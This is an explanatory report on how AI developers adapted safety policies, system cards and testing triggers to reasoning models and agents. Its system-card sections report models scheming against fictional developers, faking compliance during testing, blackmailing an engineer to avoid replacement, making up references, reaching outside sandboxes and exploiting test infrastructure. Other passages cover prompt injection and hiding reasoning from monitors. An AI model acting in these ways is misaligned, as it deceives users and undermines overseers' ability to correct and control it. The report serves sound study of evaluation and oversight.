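# How AI Developers Changed Their Safety Processes for Reasoning Models and Agents

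## Safety processes before reasoning models, and what the new models changed

An AI developer's safety process is the series of tests, decisions and safeguards that come between training a model and letting people use it. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) wrote down their first full processes in 2023 and 2024, largely for chatbots, which take in a message and send back text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers. Models that operate a browser or a terminal followed, then models that work unattended for hours or days. Each step weakened an assumption behind the existing processes. The developers have been rebuilding those processes since, some much faster than others.

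### A chatbot's path to release in mid-2024

Suppose a company is building a chatbot in mid-2024. The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Computing power of this kind is usually called compute.

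The resulting base model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant, so it then goes through post-training. The company shows the model good answers to copy, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others so that the model produces more of the rewarded kind. For a 2024 chatbot, the rewards come mostly from human judgements about which answer is better. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

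The developer then tests the model with its evaluation suite, a standing collection of tests. Those for catastrophic risks measure how much the model could help a malicious user do things such as make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Some are sets of written questions. In others, called red-teaming, specialists spend many hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. Others are controlled experiments in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. The difference between the groups' results is called the model's uplift.

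A model can score low on such a test because it refuses to share dangerous knowledge it has. The score then doesn't show what a thief could do with stolen weights. Anthropic (2023) estimated in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that someone could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, extra training, tools or repeated attempts, a process called elicitation.

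The company now compares the results with its scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework. This standing document sets out which capabilities are dangerous and what the company must do when a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. If the chatbot is below every threshold, the ordinary safeguards are enough. These are the refusals it learned in training, a usage policy, and classifiers, which are models that scan prompts and answers for harmful content. Users will try to get around these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. If the chatbot reaches a threshold, the company must add the stronger safeguards or hold the model back.

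Finally, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards, and opens the chatbot to the public. Staff keep watching for misuse, but the company has already made the main decision, which was whether to release the model.

### The first three scaling policies

Anthropic's policy came first, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards did not meet the next level's requirements.

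OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It rated models from low to critical on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI (2023) had an advisory group review the evidence and left the decision to its leadership, whom the board could overrule.

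*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and planned early-warning tests to detect when a model was approaching one. That month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first proposed the idea.

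All three developers decided when to run their tests partly by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, a training run that uses it counts as twice its actual compute.

These documents did address agents. Anthropic listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the dangers of merely possessing one. OpenAI had a scale for autonomy, which ran from single actions on explicit instruction up to a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild. Google counted any ability that a model could foreseeably gain from further training or added software. But most of these provisions applied only at levels the companies' models had not reached, so in mid-2024 the models still went through the chatbot routine. For example, Anthropic's promise to log all internal use and watch it for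 unexpected real-world actions applied from its third safety level, and its models were at the second. Google left protection against AI that acts against people to future versions of its document. At one of its higher levels, Google would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Reasoning, and ability that grows with use

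A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long line of reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the final answer, so developers can train the model at very large scale without human judges. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that this training taught the model to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop approaches that were failing.

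OpenAI also found that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computing power used for inference, which means running a trained model. Longer chains of thought use more of it, as does having the model attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt.

This broke the assumption that a model's ability tracks its pre-training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the size of the break, in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

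effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations uses 10,000 times the usual compute on each task, it should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations, because four orders of magnitude more inference compute improve performance as much as 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. The model's training compute hasn't changed, so a developer who retests only when training compute grows would see no reason to test it again.

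The formula is rough, since the studies behind it give exchange rates from 0.5 to 1, and Ord points out that with many techniques extra inference stops helping past a certain point. The gains are also largest on problems with checkable answers and on work that takes people a long time. When Ord wrote, reports suggested that larger pre-training runs had nearly stopped improving models, but Bengio and colleagues found a year later that larger runs still improved them. Pre-training compute therefore still matters, but on its own it has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

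Reasoning models also undermined the assumption that a model has a single score. A reasoning model's score depends on its budget of test-time compute, which testers have to choose. If they allow a few minutes of reasoning per question and a user later pays for several hours, the user may reach abilities that the tests missed. Ord describes this as a problem for regulation, which had tried to identify dangerous objects and would now have to deal with dangerous uses of objects. Safety teams, meanwhile, have no obvious point at which to stop trying to elicit a model's abilities, unless its scores plateau or the money runs out. The problem persists. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

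If much of a model's ability comes from expensive inference, a thief who steals its weights still has to pay for that inference. Ord therefore expects the stolen weights to be worth less than those of an equally able model whose ability comes entirely from pre-training.

Reasoning models also gave safety staff a chain of thought to examine, which is a record of the model's work in ordinary language that a person or another model can read. A chatbot's answer alone offers few clues to how the model arrived at it. OpenAI hoped to search the chain of thought one day for signs that a model was manipulating a user, provided that it was legible and faithful. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it states what actually led to the answer. Monitorability is the broader property of how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

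OpenAI therefore decided, as a rule, not to train the chain of thought to comply with company policy or to please users. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to keep the plan but stop writing it down. Because of this rule, OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw text, and it acknowledged that competitive advantage was also part of the reason. The same announcement describes teaching o1 the company's safety rules and how to reason about them, which is in slight tension with that rule. Presumably the company taught the model to consult its policies without scoring the reasoning for compliance, but the announcement doesn't explain this.

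### Tools, and harm that arrives as an action

A language model by itself produces only text. To let it act, developers add software called scaffolding, which finds commands in the model's output (open this page, run this program), carries them out and returns the results to the model as text. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a terminal. Reasoning and tool use reinforce each other. For example, a model that can plan and notice its own errors can do much more with a terminal than one that can't.

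Safety staff could reasonably treat a chatbot's answer as the hazard, because somebody had to read it and act on it before anyone came to harm. Refusals and classifiers both work by judging what a text contains, but this is not enough when a model can use tools. A command that deletes a folder contains no dangerous knowledge. Whether it does damage depends on what was in the folder and whether the user wanted it deleted, and a filter that looks for bomb recipes checks neither. There is also less time to correct mistakes. Bengio and colleagues note that when agents act on their own, people find it harder to step in before a failure causes harm.

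Tools also allowed people other than the user to attack a model. Developers had built chatbot safeguards on the assumption that any attacker would be the user. But an agent reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain a line, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model receives both instructions in one stream of text and may follow the attacker's. A check on the user's prompt would find nothing, because the user's request is harmless. Tools had therefore enlarged the model's threat surface, which is all the ways it can cause harm, be misused or be attacked.

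### Agents that run for hours, and risk before release

Judging one output at a time is no longer enough once an agent can work for a whole day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the persistence that lets such a model solve hard problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI also warns that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

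Capability tests establish what a model could do if someone wanted it to. Because an agent can make hundreds of unsupervised choices in a long run, developers also need to know what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, which chatbot tests barely covered. An alignment assessment tests whether a model tends to deceive, sabotage or exceed its instructions. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem that doesn't affect a chemistry exam in the same way. Recognising or even suspecting a test is called evaluation awareness, and Bengio and colleagues report that it became more common during 2025.

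The last assumption to change was about timing. In mid-2024, developers ran some tests during training, but the main safety check came at public release, which makes sense when the risk is that a stranger will ask a chatbot for harmful help. An agent's first users, however, are usually the developer's own staff. This internal deployment, which also includes use by the developer's own systems, may give an agent access to the company's code, its computers and perhaps the training of the next model before anyone outside the company has used it. Things can also go wrong during training, because a model has to use tools in order to learn how to use them.

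Commercial incentives push in the same direction. Ord describes a loop in which a company gives a model a large amount of inference compute, trains a new model to reproduce the improved results directly, and then repeats the process with the new model. A company that does this may put a model to its most valuable use before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and the mid-2024 safety routine included little for that period. OpenAI encountered this problem when it gave a limited number of its staff access to a long-running model. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

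## What system cards began to report

Outsiders learn about a developer's safety tests mainly from its system cards, which the developer writes itself. A typical card describes the company's own tests and safeguards, and briefly covers how the company trained the model and what outside testers found. Cards rarely include the most dangerous test questions, which could help a malicious user, or the details of training, which could help a competitor. OpenAI published its 2024 cards in line with voluntary commitments to the White House, so it had a lot of freedom to choose what to include.

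### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, is a useful baseline because it came just before the first reasoning model. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, and OpenAI devoted much of the card to the risks of speech. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested the model from early March to late June. OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o would imitate a user's voice, identify a stranger from a recording, or guess how intelligent a speaker was. New safeguards included a classifier that ended the conversation if the model's voice did not match an approved one.

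OpenAI also tested GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, and the model did badly on most of the tests. Given ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at collegiate level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, it completed some steps but never a whole task. OpenAI rated it low in every category except persuasion, where it barely reached medium because its articles and chatbots shifted political opinions more than professional writers' articles did in three of twelve comparisons.

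Two outside organisations contributed to the card. METR tested how well GPT-4o worked as an agent. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested it for the abilities required for scheming, which Apollo defines as an AI gaming its overseers to achieve a goal. Both ran their tests after OpenAI had released the text version of GPT-4o, so their findings could not have affected that release.

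OpenAI published a card for o1-preview in September 2024 and another for the full o1 in December. The main differences are these:

| | GPT-4o (August) | o1-preview (September) | o1 (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low |
| Autonomy | Low | Low | Low |
| Responses that a monitor flagged as deceptive | No such test | About 0.8% | 0.17% |
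| METR's finding | No significant gain over GPT-4 | No better than the best public model, but no confident upper limit | Similar to people given two hours per task |
| Apollo's finding | Catastrophic scheming unlikely | Capable of simple scheming | Schemed in some scenarios when given a goal |

Only the weapons risk rating changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* (2024) explains that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI rated the risk medium rather than higher because such experts already know a great deal and it found that the models did not enable non-experts to create such a threat.

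The o1-preview card also describes a kind of incident that the GPT-4o card does not. In a hacking exercise, the model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. It found a misconfigured interface, used it to list every program running on the test system, and then launched a modified copy of the target that printed the text. OpenAI considered this harmless, and The Decoder reports that the test infrastructure stayed secure. But OpenAI also saw in it "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", the tendency to acquire access and resources because they are useful for almost any goal. The hacking rating still stayed low because it measured skill and did not cover what a model does when the intended route is blocked.

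#### Monitoring the reasoning for deception

The most original part of the o1 cards was a monitor that checked the chain of thought for deception, such as signs that the model knew its answer was wrong. Futurism's *Scheming AI* reports that, in the September results, the monitor flagged about 0.8% of o1-preview's responses. Just over 0.5% of responses involved hallucinations, about two-thirds of which appeared intentional.

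*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the December card section by section. The flagged share had fallen to 0.17%. In about half of those cases, o1 withheld information because of a policy it had hallucinated. Another 0.04% of responses were intentional hallucinations, mostly plausible references that o1 made up when a user asked for sources and it couldn't check them on the web. OpenAI found no case in which o1 deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

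That is mildly reassuring, but the monitor can only catch deception that the model writes down. Mowshowitz points out that people learn to deceive without first telling themselves they are about to lie. Researchers working on faithfulness have since examined whether models do something similar.

#### What Apollo's test measured

Apollo gave o1-preview a goal in forceful terms and put it in role-play scenarios where fictional developers wanted something else. In one, the model reasoned that it could maximise economic growth only if the developers deployed it, so during testing it chose the strategy they preferred and planned to return to its goal later. In another, it edited a data file to make its preferred action look justified. Apollo concluded that o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, the kind that is usually apparent in the model's outputs.

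Mowshowitz, in *GPT-o1* (2024), took these results as proof that deceptive AI had arrived and would arise by default. Several readers disagreed. One, under the pseudonym nostalgebraist, objected that o1-preview had never deceived its actual developers. It had pursued the goal in its prompt, as instructed, and lied to characters who could neither change that goal nor read its reasoning. Mowshowitz had argued in the post that people will give AI systems goals, sometimes in exactly this sort of language. But nostalgebraist considered that a different complaint, because a model that does what its user asks isn't deceiving that user.

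The critics were right about the experiment. It showed that the model was capable of scheming for a goal someone had given it, but gave little indication of how often it would scheme unprompted. Mowshowitz's point about the goals people will set concerns misuse and careless instructions, which are serious but separate problems. Later system cards would also have to measure models' tendencies.

#### Stronger as an agent, and harder to jailbreak

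METR's results changed, but the risk ratings did not. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For the December card, METR connected a version of o1 to its own scaffolding, and the model performed about as well as people given two hours per task. About 70% of the remaining failures looked spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. METR had already achieved large gains by adjusting the scaffolding, so it did not treat the two-hour figure as a ceiling.

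The jailbreak results were mixed. On StrongReject, an academic test that scores a model against the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 22 out of 100 and o1-preview 84. According to Mowshowitz, the version of o1 in the December card scored substantially lower than o1-preview. That version resisted 94% of jailbreaks written by human red-teamers, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. But in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that o1 gives better answers once someone has got past its defences. A more capable model can therefore do more harm when a refusal fails, even if it refuses more reliably.

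### Anthropic's alignment assessment

Anthropic went further in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025), which included its first broad alignment assessment. Its staff looked for hidden goals, deceptive use of the chain of thought, willingness to sabotage safeguards, and attempts to hide dangerous abilities, among other tendencies. They tested many versions of Opus 4 during training, so the card covers how the behaviour changed as well as how the final model behaved.

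Anthropic found little evidence of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals in Opus 4. It also found that many earlier versions were far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model. Apollo tested one of those versions and found it so prone to scheming that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even internally. Anthropic then changed the training and judged that it had largely solved the problem.

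The best-known result comes from a test in which Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values and was more capable, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

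This answers part of the objection to Apollo's o1 test, because the model's reaction to being replaced was its own. But the scenario was still contrived, and the 84% figure does not estimate how often Opus 4 would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic concluded that its findings did not amount to major new risks, partly because the model generally preferred to behave safely. It released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and similar weapons, for reasons unrelated to this assessment.

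OpenAI, meanwhile, was expanding its reporting from models to whole products. Deep research, released in February 2025, is an agent that browses the web for many minutes and writes a report. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis published by the research organisation FAR.AI, criticised OpenAI for rating the underlying model medium risk while only promising a system card. The card, when published, covered hazards that depend on the product's tools, such as prompt injection from web pages and compiling personal information from many sites. The card for ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a browser and other software, followed in July. With it, OpenAI introduced a new set of tests based on conversations resembling real ones, which soon became necessary for its other models.

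### When refusal tests stopped being informative

In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its standard test for disallowed content, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, was more or less saturated. Recent models scored almost perfectly, so the test was no longer useful for measuring incremental changes in safety. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the results.

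Its replacement, the Production Benchmarks, instead uses conversations that represent what people write to ChatGPT and run over many turns, so a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually. The new test was hard enough to expose problems the old one would probably have missed. For example, gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions, was significantly worse than GPT-4o at handling threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures on sexually exploitative content to be of low severity.

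StrongReject also left little room for improvement. GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, responded safely to at least 99.5% of the benchmark's jailbreak prompts in every category. OpenAI had changed the scoring, so this figure isn't comparable with the earlier score of 84.

For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also ran its deception monitor on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older reasoning model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. These rates can be compared with each other, but not with the 0.17% for o1, because the conversations and the definitions of deception had changed. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is in the set, so it may not hold for real traffic.

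The GPT-5 system card includes tests on tasks that the model cannot complete. In one, OpenAI disabled a browsing tool and checked whether gpt-5-thinking would admit that it couldn't look something up. The model gave a deceptive response 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, the rates were 9% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for o3. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, so these results show that the training worked on problems the company already knew about, but they are weaker evidence about forms of deception that nobody had thought to train against.

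### The contents of the latest cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) shows how far system cards have moved from a list of forbidden questions. OpenAI replaced StrongReject with attacks that probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. For self-harm and other mental health topics, it tested the model in long conversations with a simulated user and counted every unsafe reply. Older tests had checked only the last reply.

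These tests are deliberately hard, and OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. A score on them therefore can't tell anyone how often things go wrong in normal use. To estimate that, OpenAI piloted another method:

1. It took anonymised conversations that people had recently had with the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking.
2. It removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new one.
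3. It labelled the new replies automatically and extrapolated from them to ordinary traffic.

Using this method, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, before counting any other safeguard. That is about one violation in 2,100 outputs. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that it cannot fully reconstruct the circumstances of a real conversation. People might also have written different messages to the new model from the start. OpenAI mainly uses the estimates to check that a new model isn't much worse than the last one, and they don't seem reliable enough for much more than that.

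Other tests in the card cover actions the model takes. OpenAI measured whether GPT-5.4 Thinking would destroy a user's work during a clean-up task, and whether it could undo its own changes after a long session without undoing the user's. It also tested whether the model asks for confirmation before taking risky actions on a computer. OpenAI acknowledged that it drew the prompt-injection test attacks from the same data it had used to train the model, so the scores don't show how well the model would resist new kinds of attack.

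OpenAI now also reports on the chain of thought, and in April 2026 it added a section on it to the GPT-5 card, eight months after the card was first published. Monitorability was somewhat lower for GPT-5.4 Thinking than for GPT-5 Thinking, and the substantial drops were in two groups of tests. After reading individual cases, OpenAI suspected that faulty grading caused much of the drop, and it decided to leave those tests out of future cards until it had fixed them. A related set of tests measures how well a model can control its reasoning on request, for instance by writing only in lowercase. A model that can do this might also be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning as requested in only 0.3% of chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long.

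Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and reported how often the model reached outside it, a measure that would make no sense for a chatbot. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. In November 2025, Google split its reporting on Gemini 3 Pro between a short model card and a separate report on the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework.

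### Evidence that the developer selects

Longer cards have not settled the main criticism, which is that a company chooses the tests, runs most of them, and decides which results to publish. OpenAI gave plausible reasons for its plan to leave out two groups of tests, and it published the poor results first. But a company with worse motives could drop an inconvenient test in the same way, and readers would struggle to tell the difference.

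Independent results are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Almost all results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and developers' own reports were the worst in this respect. The collection covers far more than safety tests at the leading companies, so the exact percentages may not apply to system cards, but the findings suggest that outsiders would often be unable to check a card's figures.

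Outside testers help only partly. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested o1 before its release, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* presents their findings. In its system card, OpenAI mentioned consulting the institutes but did not include the results. METR groups its evaluations by whether the developer took part, and it evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without the developer's help. Testers working this way generally have to wait until a model is public.

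A system card can also report results from an earlier version of a model than the one released. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers noticed that it scored below o1-preview on several tests in its card. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon explained that the company had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier version, which followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better. He wrote that the company had to produce more of these cards because progress was so rapid. He added that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show its full abilities.

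Mowshowitz found this unacceptable, and he was right on the central point. A low score from a weaker version does little to establish that a stronger one is safe, so the purpose roon described requires testing the final model. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released o1 and had received no substantive answer when he published two days later. He assumed that METR had tested the final version, but METR later confirmed that it had also tested an earlier one, as the card had disclosed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* nevertheless rated o1's safety reporting the most transparent among the models it compared, because OpenAI gave results from both before and after it applied safeguards. Both judgements can be correct, because a card can report thoroughly on a version that differs from the released one.

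#### The dispute over "pro" versions

OpenAI sells some of its reasoning models in a more expensive "pro" version, which uses more test-time compute on each question. The GPT-5 version does this in parallel, which generally means making several attempts at the same problem. The first pro version, o1 pro, was released with o1 in December 2024, and Mowshowitz complained that o1's system card didn't indicate that anyone had tested it. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the card for o3, saying the two used the same underlying model.

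Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that the document is called a system card because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He argued that if OpenAI had skipped the full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so.

For GPT-5, OpenAI stated that it had not repeated the general safety tests on the pro setting because the results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies" for it. OpenAI did run the biology tests on the pro version, because extra parallel compute can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the threshold for high capability in biology.

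The ordinary model is a fairly good proxy for the pro version in tests of refusals, because a model that reliably declines a request will usually decline it in every parallel attempt. It is a weaker proxy in tests of ability. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and can recognise a correct solution. With 16 parallel attempts, its chance of success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. OpenAI's hacking tests for GPT-5 partly address this, because they counted a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Such a test can even overstate what a pro version would achieve, since the pro version has to identify the successful attempt. But not every capability test is scored this way, and a user can also run a pro version many times.

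The exception for biology is probably the right principle. If a model is far below a threshold, some extra compute is unlikely to matter, and if the developer already treats it as above the threshold, the stronger safeguards apply anyway. The untested version matters most when the ordinary model falls just short of the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity, so the main open question for its pro version was AI self-improvement. OpenAI saw no plausible chance that the ordinary model would reach that threshold. Critics of the release replied that they had no way to tell whether the pro version needed its own tests or whether OpenAI had run any internally.

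Developers can report on parallel-reasoning systems separately, as Google did in August 2025 with a model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A developer that decides a full set of tests isn't worth running can at least list which tests it skipped and why, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

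## When a model must be tested: from training compute to capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, allowed about a month for a full round of tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers can't spend that long on every version of a model, so a scaling policy needs a trigger, a rule for when the next round is due. The trigger has to leave a margin so that a model that looks safe in one round can't become dangerous before the next. In 2023 and 2024, the leading developers measured that margin mainly in effective compute.

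### The first triggers

| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | Three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2×, or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" | None |
| Google, May 2024 | 6× | Three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4× | Six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation |

OpenAI chose the smallest compute multiple and set no fixed time between tests, though it also promised to test as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". Google described its figures as an aim.

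Anyone with the right records can count the operations in a training run, but the effect of a better algorithm can't be counted this way, so Anthropic defined effective compute by performance. A K-fold increase in effective compute meant that a model improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have if trained with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to track this improvement during pre-training, on datasets covering subjects such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

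The time limits covered improvements made to a model after pre-training, such as fine-tuning (further training of the base model), better prompts and better scaffolding. Anthropic counted these in calendar months because it had no metric for their effect. If a model met neither condition, version 2.2 required no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order it. For a model just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

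### What reinforcement learning adds to the count

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with C = 10²⁵ operations, then turns it into a reasoning model by spending a tenth as much compute on reinforcement learning. The ratio of new to old training compute is:

(C + 0.1C) / C = 1.1

Reinforcement learning does not add nearly enough compute to reach any of the multiples in the table. It would have to use as much compute as all of pre-training to reach OpenAI's twofold trigger, three times as much to reach Anthropic's, and five times as much to reach Google's.

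The tenth is a hypothetical figure, but this kind of training has improved models' performance. In its announcement of o1, OpenAI reported that with one attempt per problem, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad.

Test-time compute then raised the score again. o1 solved 83% of the problems when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Only the scoring function required new training, so the ratio would still be about 1.1.

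At Ord's rough exchange rate of 0.7, multiplying effective compute by k is equivalent to multiplying inference by k^(1/0.7). Using only about 2.7 times the usual inference therefore matches the increase in effective compute that triggers testing at OpenAI, compared with 7 times at Anthropic and 13 times at Google. A customer can reach any of these levels by running the model repeatedly, without the developer changing anything.

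The policies look somewhat better on a generous reading. Anthropic defined effective compute by performance, so a large jump in mathematics could in principle have counted as a large increase. But it planned to measure that performance during pre-training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have called o1 a major algorithmic breakthrough, and it did test both o1-preview and o1. The numerical part of the rule had become irrelevant to these models, and the decision to test them rested on judgement.

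Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest how long a trigger based only on pre-training could have gone without firing. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the company's measurements of perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the negative average of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

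Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Because chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity, a testing trigger based on perplexity would have missed most of what changed with o1, o3 and GPT-5.

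The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement problem, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of text it could be sure the models had not trained on. Pre-training has also been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a compute or perplexity trigger would probably fire more often now than in 2025.

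### Replacing the multiples

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, contains no compute multiple. OpenAI observed that reasoning advances could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", and that it was releasing better models more often as a result. Its new rule covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless the company has already documented safeguards for the risks involved. OpenAI gives four examples:

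- every frontier model it plans to release
- any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights
- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

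The third example is the most important departure from using training compute to decide when to test. A new tool or a new group of users can make a model more dangerous even if its weights don't change, and OpenAI now treats that as a reason to test. OpenAI also says its capability tests should use the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolding, and that any one result is a lower bound on what users may achieve.

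But the rule requires OpenAI to judge whether a model might reach a threshold before running the tests that would show this. That is easy for a new flagship model, which gets tested regardless, but much harder for a small update, because OpenAI has to notice an unexpected jump in capability before it knows to look for one. The examples also don't show whether a larger budget of test-time compute, such as o3-pro's, counts as a significant change. In unclear cases, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.

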